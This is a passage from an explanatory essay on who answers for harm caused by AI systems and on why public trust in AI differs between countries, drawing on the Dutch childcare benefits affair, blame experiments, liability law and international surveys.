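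For accountability, Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman who can't punish anyone may still expose bad practice, and parliament can then press a minister to correct it. In some traditions, there would be other forums too, such as the kin group of a Māori claimant.

The word "accountability" is also hard to translate. Bovens notes that French, Portuguese, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent and don't separate accountability from responsibility. People might therefore take a translated survey question about who "is responsible" for a refusal to mean who caused it, who deserves blame or who must put it right. But people can want accountability without using a separate word for it. The experts interviewed by Oguine and colleagues, for example, expressed that wish when they spoke of transparency.

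### The responsibility gap

We normally blame people only for what they can control. A driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she drove carefully and had the car checked regularly. The philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this principle to machines that learn. Their behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict, so their designers, owners and users have only limited control over it. If these people are blameless and it makes no sense to blame the machine, nobody is to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) credits Matthias with starting the modern debate about this "responsibility gap".

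Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft had reasons for the attack, though not good ones. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also thinks nobody can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer. Since a just war requires somebody to bear responsibility for the deaths, he concludes that armies must not use such weapons.

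One reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes optimists who think designers can bridge the gap by readily taking responsibility for any harm their systems cause. The city could do this by naming a manager who answers for every refusal and by making the vendor pay for errors in its software. The manager could not excuse herself by saying that nobody foresaw a particular error, because she took the job knowing that the system would make some.

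Sparrow could answer that a signature doesn't make someone guilty, since an officer who agreed to answer for the aircraft still neither ordered the bombing nor could have stopped it. This objection seems right about punishment, but much less so about explanation and repair. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish a gap in culpability from a gap in public accountability, where citizens can't get an explanation for an agency's decision. Naming someone in advance to answer for a system can close the accountability gap even if the culpability gap remains. The refused claimant mainly needs a correct calculation and her money, and she can get both without anyone proving that the manager is to blame.

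Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame when an automated system fails. If an office gives a caseworker two minutes per file and marks her down for disagreeing with the software, naming her as the responsible person mostly protects her superiors. Whoever answers for the system needs enough time and authority to change what it does.

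### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, nobody effectively answered for a benefits system that used AI. Parents there can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare, which the tax authority formerly paid out and policed. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the applications with high scores but could not see why the model had scored them highly.

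A family that failed a check could lose its allowance for the whole year over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, because the authority read the law as all or nothing. It demanded tens of thousands of euros from some parents and treated many of them as fraudsters, which kept them from ordinary repayment plans. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, and people with an immigrant background were heavily overrepresented among them.

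Nearly all of Bovens's elements existed on paper. Parents could appeal, but they often couldn't find out what they had done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages that were almost completely blacked out. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 and called for compensation, but he couldn't order it. The highest administrative court had the power to help, but it accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The parents had forums, but the authority didn't explain itself properly and faced few consequences.

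Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath that November. In December it published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", criticising parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

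This only partly restored accountability. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and formed another government, and many parents waited years for their full compensation. The model was only one cause of the harm. Some families came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childcare agency, and legislators and judges were responsible for the all-or-nothing rule. But the affair is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because people chose the nationality indicator, hid the reasons from the staff and demanded the money back, and they could have done otherwise.

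### Does culture change who gets the blame?

Research from before modern AI gives some reason to expect that people in different countries would blame different parties. *Culture and the construal of agency* (Menon, Morris and colleagues, 1999) proposed that North Americans see individuals as free agents, while East Asians see them as constrained and attribute more agency to groups. The first study compared newspaper articles about "rogue traders", bank employees whose unauthorised deals caused scandals. American papers mentioned the trader more, while Japanese papers referred more to the organisation. Participants in the United States and Hong Kong showed the same pattern when explaining the behaviour of a maladjusted team member. A third study compared how people explained the same act when an individual did it and when a group did it, and found a similar result.

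Zemba, Young and Morris later argued that East Asian observers also blame managers for what the group did, even if the managers took no part in it. On this view, a director in Tokyo who arrived after the office bought its AI system might still owe the public an apology, while people in Chicago would want to know who signed the contract.

Newer experiments with AI have found smaller differences. Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into a story and gave it to 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was human in half the versions and an AI in the other half. Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

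In all three countries, people held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 in the same order. The average for pilot and general together hardly changed. People seem to have wanted to assign about the same amount of responsibility and to have shifted some of it from the pilot to the general when the pilot was an AI.

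Japanese participants clearly held the general responsible whichever pilot he sent, while Americans and Germans did so only when he sent the AI, which fits the older research. The effect of the AI did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but with about 50 people per version in each country, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), who presented Americans and Japanese with moral dilemmas and also found similar patterns of blame for robots. All of these countries are rich democracies, so the agreement may not extend to Kenya or Bangladesh.

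*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) compared responses from 1,802 participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. They read about Robin, who writes a blog post by hand, with an ordinary language model or with one trained on Robin's own writing, then skims the post and publishes it. In the harmful version, the post is full of disinformation. On a scale from 0 to 100, British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing by hand. American and Chinese participants showed no clear difference, and a programming error spoiled the comparison for Singapore.

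The Americans were closer to the Chinese than to the British on this point, so the results don't divide East from West. A smaller effect appeared only in China, where people blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalised model than the ordinary one, but it was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for attitudes to technology. Comparisons between the countries also need care because the researchers excluded 30% of the British participants and only about 10% of the Chinese, mostly for failing a comprehension check. They collected the data in 2023, when few people had much experience of such tools.

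These experiments measured blame or causal explanations, which are only part of accountability. None of them covered who should explain the harm, to whom, or what should happen next. Two people could blame the general equally but want different outcomes, such as a court martial or a public apology.

### Where blame for the machine ends up

Philosophers who disagree about responsibility gaps mostly agree that blaming AI makes no sense, but many people do it. On average, Kneer and Christen's participants rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed an AI system more than its user and rated its ability to foresee the outcome at 68 points, compared with 38 for the user.

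An AI system can't pay damages, so a court has to assign its share of the blame to somebody else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who gets that share. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks, 36% had put some fault on the AI in at least one case.

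In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants gave identical first answers and then diverged:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First answer of all three** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| **Second answer, participant A** | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| **Second answer, participant B** | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| **Second answer, participant C** | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

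Participant A moved all of the AI's blame to the company, B spread it in proportion to the earlier shares, and C put more on the victim and the user while reducing the company's share. If the company should take on all of the AI's blame, 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI assigned some of that blame wrongly. If spreading it in proportion is also acceptable, 27% did.

These differences can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose the leak did $100,000 of damage. Under rules that only deduct the victim's share of fault, the victim would be owed $90,000 under A's division and $75,000 under C's. If each defendant owes only its own share and the user can't pay, the victim would collect $55,000 under A's division and $30,000 under C's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect the full amount they are owed from any party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care.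 Victims would still lose the share of fault the jury assigned them, but not the share of a user who can't pay.

The study used only American participants, who decided alone and online, whereas real jurors deliberate. But it describes a risk for the benefits claimant too. People who at first blame the software for misreading her payslip may end up blaming her for the blurry photograph. Claimants may also blame themselves, as some of the Indian users in Kapania's research did.

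Caseworkers may also take on too much blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests this idea by asking people to imagine approving loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system, and to rate their own responsibility when the result is bad. It argues that people hold themselves more responsible when their partner is a machine. The usual fear is the opposite, that staff will blame the computer, and both could happen in the same office.

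Companies may have a reason to make their systems seem more like people. In three studies reported in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people who perceived a mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for moral wrongs, and warned that this could make AI a convenient scapegoat. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in it, with correlations of about 0.1. But they asked whether participants saw a mind in the AI systems they used every day, not in the ones in the cases. How a company describes the particular system that caused the harm may matter more than what people think of AI in general.

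### What 80,508 Claude users worried about

Experiments with invented cases don't show whether unclear liability worries people in ordinary life. The largest body of evidence on that is *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 by the AI company Anthropic. During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

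A version of Claude conducted the interviews. According to Anthropic, researchers set the goals and refined an interview guide that Claude had drafted, and Claude adapted its follow-up questions to each answer. It asked people what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had already taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories. A person could raise several concerns.

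Of those interviewed, 67% had a positive view of AI overall, and about 81% said it had taken a step towards what they wanted. The share with a positive view ranged from 64% in Western Europe to 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, most often unreliability, followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Worry about jobs predicted a person's overall view of AI better than any other concern.

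About 15% worried about governance, which includes missing laws, unclear liability when AI causes harm and too little democratic oversight. The figure was 19% in Oceania, 18% in North America and 12% in East Asia. Worry about surveillance and privacy varied more, from 17% in Western Europe to 7% in East Asia. East Asians were more likely than average to worry about losing the ability to think for themselves (18%) and losing meaning in life (13%). In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America.

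The gap of six percentage points is too large to be due to chance, given roughly 23,000 interviews from North America and 10,000 from East Asia. But it is modest, since more than 80% of people in each region didn't mention governance.

The more serious limits concern who took part and how Anthropic collected and sorted the answers. The participants already used Claude and had agreed to talk to it, so they probably liked AI more than their neighbours did. Anthropic didn't offer Claude in mainland China, so "East Asia" mostly means places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Some people may have hesitated to criticise AI companies to a chatbot made by one. Claude also coded the answers, and if it recognised worries about liability more easily in English than in Korean, part of the regional gap would come from the coding. Anthropic designed the study and published the results, and it also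 sells Claude. It acknowledges that its users had already found AI valuable and that asking about hopes first may have made the answers more positive.

Even a perfectly measured gap wouldn't show that East Asians care less about accountability. Somebody in Seoul may not mention liability because she expects the government to deal with it, or because she worries more about losing her ability to think. Somebody in Lagos may have given up on getting redress from any large institution, whether or not AI is involved. The interviewer asked what could go wrong, but not who people would expect to answer for it. Kneer and Christen's Japanese participants held the general responsible whichever pilot he sent, so they do seem to care about that question.

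### Who is legally answerable?

The European Union has gone furthest in making software companies pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Its new product liability directive (European Union, 2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, however the supplier delivers it. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the law eases this burden of proof without removing it, and sets an order in which businesses along the supply chain become liable. Online platforms can also be liable for defective products sold through them, as the European Parliament notes in a separate summary.

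The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", but the old rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, continue only for products released before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

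The directive also bears on Matthias's problem. Rödl & Partner's *The New Product Liability Directive and Innovations in AI* explains that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If an update or continued learning changes the system substantially, the law treats it as a new product from that moment. The provider can therefore be liable for harm it didn't foresee and doesn't deserve blame for. Like advance assignment, this separates paying for harm from being guilty of it.

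In the United States, liability for harm caused by an AI system depends mainly on state law. Nguyen and colleagues report that no American jurisdiction has made companies that are not at fault liable for their AI products. A victim usually has to show that somebody breached a duty of care. States differ in how they treat shared fault, and in a few, victims who are even slightly at fault get nothing. In certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

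American courts could also treat an AI system like an employee. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer liable for all the damages. If judges treated software the same way, a company could not reduce its share by blaming its system's autonomy.

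China has no general law on liability for AI. Its 2023 rules make companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for its output, as producers of online content. In a case reported in early 2026, a man sued after a chatbot gave him wrong information about a college and then promised to compensate him if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim, ruling that the chatbot could not make a binding promise because it isn't a legal person, and that the company would be liable only if it had been at fault.

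South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to provide human oversight and user protection for high-impact systems, and larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. That gives the authorities somebody to question before any harm occurs, but the Act doesn't settle who compensates a victim. Korea's product liability law imposes liability without fault, but it defines products as movable goods, so it may not cover standalone software.

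Most of this law would do little for the refused claimant. The EU directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but she has mainly lost money. It would not have compensated the Dutch parents for their repayments either. In all four places, her best route is usually to challenge the office's decision. She would have to show that the decision was wrong, but not that the software was defective. If she has already lost her flat by the time she wins, she will probably need a separate claim against the city, and may have to prove that somebody there was at fault.

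## Why do people in some countries trust AI more than in others?

People in poorer countries tend to report more trust in AI than people in richer ones. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study funded by the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. By country, the share ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland.

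The study defined trust as a willingness to rely on a system's output and to share information with it, and counted people who were only "somewhat willing" as trusting it. Each participant answered about one kind of AI, chosen at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring, or AI in general. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries.

People everywhere rated AI higher on ability than on safety and ethics. Overall, 65% thought AI systems were accurate and helpful, while 52% thought their use was safe and ethical. In Finland, half thought AI provided a helpful service and a third thought it was safe and secure, compared with 83% and 72% in Egypt.

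A few countries from the survey by Gillespie and colleagues show how the answers go together:

| | Trust in AI (1–7) | Expected benefits (1–5) | Perceived risks (1–5) | Current laws are adequate (1–7) | Had AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nigeria** | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 71% |
| **India** | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 64% |
| **China** | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 64% |
| **Norway** | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 42% |
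| **South Korea** | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 36% |
| **United States** | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 28% |
| **Japan** | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 21% |
| **Finland** | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 31% |

Trust in AI differs widely between the countries at the extremes, but much less between most others. If answers follow bell curves of similar width, a random Nigerian participant would trust AI more than a random Finnish one about 85% of the time. A random participant from an emerging economy would trust AI more than one from an advanced economy only about 63% of the time. Under the same assumption, roughly a tenth of the variation in trust is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country.

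### What the 2026 surveys add

The newest surveys measure feelings and expectations more than trust. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. Pew questioned more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). In the median country, 37% were more worried than excited about AI and 41% felt both equally. People in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries, according to *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026).

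Gallup also polled 37 countries and got a more favorable result. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the countries. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives. People in Western countries were again among the worried, according to Diego-Rosell (2026) in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*.

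Pew's and Gallup's findings about how people feel may be compatible. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often feel both. Someone who feels both may tell one pollster that AI will improve her life and another that she is as worried as she is excited.

People in two countries can make the same forecast about AI and feel quite differently about it, so no single survey question is enough to compare their attitudes. In Pew's 2026 survey, roughly seven in ten South Koreans or more expected AI to lead to job losses over the next two decades. Yet Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Americans also expect job losses, but Pew Research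 Center (2026) found that 52% of them were more concerned than excited in June, up from 37% in 2021.

The broad pattern of richer countries worrying more does recur across these surveys. It also matches the regional pattern in the Anthropic interviews.

### What people expect of governments that use AI

A person may trust a chatbot with a recipe and not trust a benefits office that uses similar software. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey, mostly of rich democracies, that asked how confident people were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things:

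| Expected outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where AI is used | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

These figures are people's predictions, so the 34% for transparency doesn't mean that only a third of people want it. Thirty-five percent of respondents weren't confident of any of the six, and for each item up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know.

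An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, asked about a use of AI closer to the benefits office example, which was helping to process and approve applications for social programmes. About 40% of respondents thought this was good for users, 25% thought it wasn't, and 30% were unsure.

In the 2025 results, people who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in public institutions aren't necessarily more hopeful than countries with low trust. A small invented example shows how a pattern can hold for people but not for countries.

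In country A, 70% of people trust the government. Of those, 40% are hopeful about its AI, compared with 10% of the rest. In country B, only 30% trust the government, but 60% of them are hopeful about its AI, compared with 30% of the rest. In both countries, the share of hopeful people is 30 points higher among those who trust the government. Yet more people are hopeful overall in B (39%) than in A (31%), because something other than trust makes both groups more hopeful in B.

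That other thing could be the service people have now, since they compare a system with what it would replace. If caseworkers in A are quick and fair, a claimant there has little to gain from software and could end up with worse service. The OECD data don't test this explanation, but it fits Finland fairly well. Finns were the least willing of all 47 nations to trust AI, yet 79% expect public agencies to use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, compared with 52% across the OECD, and 56% expect the government to regulate new technologies appropriately, compared with 42%.

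Norway's results show how much a country's measured trust in AI depends on the question asked. More than half of Norwegians told Gillespie and colleagues that they were willing to trust AI, one of the highest shares among advanced economies. But in the OECD survey, more than 40% of Norwegians had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, which puts Norway among the most sceptical countries surveyed.

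### Do people trust AI more because they need it more?

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers more to people in emerging economies because it can fill serious gaps, for example where doctors are scarce. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues add that people there may see AI as a way to speed up economic progress. Their data give this some support. Among people with experience of the AI they were asked about, 82% in emerging economies had felt or seen benefits from it, compared with 65% in advanced ones. The gap was particularly wide for fairness, with 66% in emerging economies having seen AI make things fairer, compared with 43% in advanced ones.

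However, rich people trust AI more than their poorer compatriots do, which suggests that need does not explain trust. Participants who placed themselves in a high income group were about twice as likely to trust AI as those in a low one (69% against 32%). The OECD also found more scepticism among people with money worries. Perhaps trust depends more on how much people expect to gain from AI than on how much they lack. An accountant in Lagos, for example, may expect to gain more from a chatbot than a street trader does.

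National income also predicts trust in AI poorly outside the extremes. More than half of people in Singapore, Norway, Spain and Israel were willing to trust AI, compared with fewer than half in Poland, Chile and Colombia.

### Does familiarity breed trust or worry?

Pew researcher Moira Fagan links fear of job losses to how much people have heard about AI, The News International reports. People in richer countries have read and heard more about it, and those who have heard more are more likely to expect it to destroy jobs. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 12% of Kenyans, according to IT-Online. People in wealthy countries with many daily users also tend to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

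Trust in AI has also fallen as more people have used it. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of their countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Over the next two years, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. In Japan, willingness fell from 43% to 21%. Gillespie and colleagues think people learned about AI's limits by using it. That would be good news, since people's trust is closer to being warranted when it falls in response to errors they see. But news coverage could also have lowered trust, even among people who had never used a chatbot.

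The pattern is reversed among individuals, where people who use AI more often tend to trust it more (a correlation of 0.48). In the OECD survey, people who felt able to explain AI to others were confident of an average of 0.74 more of the six outcomes than otherwise similar people who didn't know what AI was.

If trust in AI leads people to use it, users will look more trusting than non-users even in years when both groups are losing trust. Early adopters of a technology also tend to be its fans, and more sceptical people join them as adoption spreads. A government therefore can't tell from a correlation between use and trust whether giving its citizens chatbots would make them more trusting.

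The same caution applies to AI literacy. In emerging economies, 50% of participants had some AI training, compared with 32% in advanced ones, and people with training were much more likely to trust AI (60% against 37%). Training might give people sound reasons to trust AI, or it might attract people who are already enthusiastic about it. Most of the literacy measures also rely on people's own ratings of how well they understand AI, and people who overrate their understanding may overrate AI too.

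### Confidence in institutions

Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to test which attitudes best predict trust in AI. The strongest predictor by far was confidence in institutions, meaning the belief that current laws make AI safe and that governments, companies and universities will use it in the public interest. When this confidence was one standard deviation higher, trust was 0.62 standard deviations higher, with the other factors held constant. The corresponding figures were 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI literacy and −0.08 for perceived risks. Together, these four factors accounted for 79% of the variation in trust.

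These numbers are high partly because the questions overlap. Someone who is confident that technology companies will use AI in the public interest has nearly said that they trust AI. Each person also answers both questions in the same sitting, so their mood that day affects both answers. Gillespie and colleagues warn against interpreting the links as causal.

The OECD's analysis supports them, however. It used a different questionnaire and compared people within the same country, and a belief about rules was again the best predictor. People who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident of 0.75 more of the six outcomes on average, a bigger difference than the OECD found for age, sex or education. Much of what these surveys record as trust in AI may be what Yamagishi calls assurance, a sense that somebody will punish misuse.

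Confidence in regulators varies widely between countries. ISCA, Singapore's institute of chartered accountants, cites survey figures in which 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans. Singapore is much richer than Indonesia, so confidence in regulators is a better clue than income to why Southeast Asians are relaxed about AI.

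Attitudes to foreign regulators seem to depend on foreign policy as much as on AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People with a favourable view of one of these powers were more likely to trust it on AI. In seven middle-income countries in 2026, the median was 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The two sets of medians cover different countries, so they don't show that trust in China rose, though Fagan says that favourable views of China have climbed in many middle-income countries. Views of a country may also affect trust in its AI products, as the survey of Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT suggested.

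High-trust countries aren't more hopeful about AI, even though confidence in institutions matters so much. This is partly because the OECD's finding concerns trust in public institutions generally, while Gillespie and colleagues asked about laws and organisations that deal with AI. Finns may think well of their civil service and still doubt that anybody has AI under control. The OECD survey also leaves out Nigeria, India and China, where confidence in AI laws and trust in AI are both very high, and a link that is obvious across 47 varied countries can disappear when the countries surveyed are more alike.

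### Democracy

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined the Melbourne averages with a democracy index that scores each country from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries tended to trust AI less. Each extra point on the index went with 0.18 points less trust on the seven-point scale, and the index alone accounted for 47% of the variation in trust between countries.

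Much of this link disappeared when Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for national income, age, sex, education and AI literacy. Each additional point on the democracy scale was then associated with only 0.04 points less trust, which was no longer statistically significant. At that rate, a five-point difference in democracy would account for about 0.2 of the 2.1-point difference in trust between Nigeria and Finland. Democracy's links with acceptance of AI and with the perceived trustworthiness of AI also shrank but stayed significant. So the evidence that people in democracies think less well of AI is stronger than the evidence that they are less willing to rely on it.

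For those two attitudes, the link also held after controlling for individualism, the degree to which a culture puts the person before the group. The general pattern persisted when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. That makes it unlikely that AI's effects on politics produced the result.

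They suggest that people who live with unexplained official decisions may get used to them and question a machine's decisions less. These people may have learned to defer to authority, or they may defend their institutions because the alternative is to feel constantly wronged. The survey tested none of these explanations. Differences in press freedom would be a simpler one, since a scandal like the Dutch childcare benefits affair might never have reached the public in an authoritarian state.

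The full model has 11 predictors, which is a lot for only 47 countries, and adding a few countries could change the results. Kiss and Rosa-García describe a smaller study of 4,004 people in eight European countries. It also found more positive attitudes to AI in flawed democracies than in full ones, but no difference in trust in AI solutions.

### Do the answers mean the same thing?

All these explanations assume that the gap is real, but people with the same attitudes may answer surveys differently in different countries. Suppose a survey asks 100 people in each of two countries whether they are willing to trust AI. In each country, 20 would never rely on an AI system, 50 would rely on one only for small matters, and 30 would rely on one for important matters too. In the first country, the 50 tick "somewhat willing". In the second, people think it immodest to sound enthusiastic, so the 50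 tick "neither willing nor unwilling". A newspaper would report that 80% of people trust AI in the first country and 30% in the second.

The survey in this example lacks *measurement invariance*, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. One can write a person's answer as

answer = a + b × attitude

where *b* is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude, and *a* is where people start on the scale. To compare the average trust of two countries, researchers need both *a* and *b* to be the same in each. If *b* is 1 in both, but *a* is 0 in one and 1 in the other, two people with an attitude of 4 will answer 4 and 5. Researchers can still study relationships in such data, for instance whether people who trust the government also trust AI. They can't rank the countries.

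When answering surveys, some people tend to agree with whatever they read, some choose the ends of a scale, and others stay near the middle. These habits are called *response styles*. If a response style is more common in one country than in others, it will look like a difference of opinion.

Translation can cause the same problem. Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate their questions and different translators translate them back into English. They also report that each of their scales was reliable, meaning that people answered related questions consistently. These precautions are sensible, but they don't guarantee invariance. The people in the invented example could answer every question consistently and the comparison would still be wrong.

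On a five-point scale, Nigerians rated the benefits of AI at 4.1 and the risks at 3.2 on average, while Finns rated them at 2.8 and 3.4. Subtracting risks from benefits gives +0.9 for Nigeria and −0.6 for Finland, a gap of 1.5 points. This is a rough check on whether Nigerians simply tend to agree with everything, because a habit that raised all of a country's answers equally would cancel out in the subtraction. Chileans seem more inclined to give high ratings in general, with 3.9 for benefits and 3.7 for risks.

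So a general tendency to agree can't explain away the contrast between Nigeria and Finland. But the check doesn't remove every bias. If people in one country think it polite or modern to speak well of technology, they will exaggerate its benefits and play down its risks, and subtracting one from the other will increase the distortion.

### Who answers, and how freely?

Gillespie and colleagues recruited participants from online panels of people who had signed up to take surveys. In Finland, 35% of their participants had a university degree, compared with 87% in India, 82% in Egypt and 78% in Nigeria. They acknowledge that such samples tend to overrepresent educated, urban, younger and richer people in emerging economies, and these are mostly the groups that trust AI more everywhere.

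Across the whole survey, 52% of graduates and 39% of non-graduates were willing to trust AI, a difference of 13 points. If that difference held in India, replacing every graduate in the sample with a non-graduate would lower India's figure by about 11 points, from 76% to 65%, which is still far above Finland's. Gillespie and colleagues also found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education.

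But Nigerians without a degree who take surveys online are still unlike most Nigerians without a degree. According to the survey, 71% of Nigerians had received AI training, which is hard to believe of the whole country when only 12% of Kenyans told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI. The surveys also seem to conflict over who uses AI. Gallup associates heavy daily use with rich countries, while Gillespie and colleagues found daily use at work twice as common in emerging economies (24% against 12%). This difference is probably due in large part to the online panels. The panels' figures for Nigeria, India and Egypt are best read as the views of educated people who are online.

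People in countries that punish criticism may also hide their views, and say they have confidence in their government's use of AI when they don't. This could explain part of the link between weak democracy and favourable attitudes. It should matter less for questions about whether people would rely on a chatbot's answer, since few governments care about that. It also can't explain why more than half of participants were willing to trust AI in India, Brazil and South Africa, where governments do lose elections.

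Researchers can test whether people hide their opinions out of fear by using a *list experiment*. They show half the participants three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to use AI fairly". If the first half agree with 1.5 statements on average and the second half with 2.1, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though no participant has revealed their own opinion of it. If 90% say they agree when asked openly, about 30% are probably concealing a doubt. The size of the problem will remain a guess until researchers run such experiments about AI in several authoritarian countries.

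### Which people, and which AI?

Researchers who study trust between people have faced a related difficulty for decades. They usually ask whether "most people" can be trusted, but respondents decide for themselves who "most people" are. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel examined this in 2011 with data from 51 countries. They compared answers to the usual question with answers about specific groups. Some groups were close to the respondent, such as family and neighbours, and others were distant, such as strangers and people of another religion or nationality.

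In 41 of the 51 countries, respondents took "most people" to mean mainly distant groups, as researchers had hoped. But the range of people they had in mind, which Delhey and colleagues call the *radius* of trust, varied a good deal. It was wider in rich countries and much narrower in Confucian ones such as China. A Chinese respondent who says that most people can be trusted may be thinking largely of people she knows, while a Swede who gives the same answer is also thinking of strangers. Adjusting for the radius moved some countries a long way up or down the ranking.

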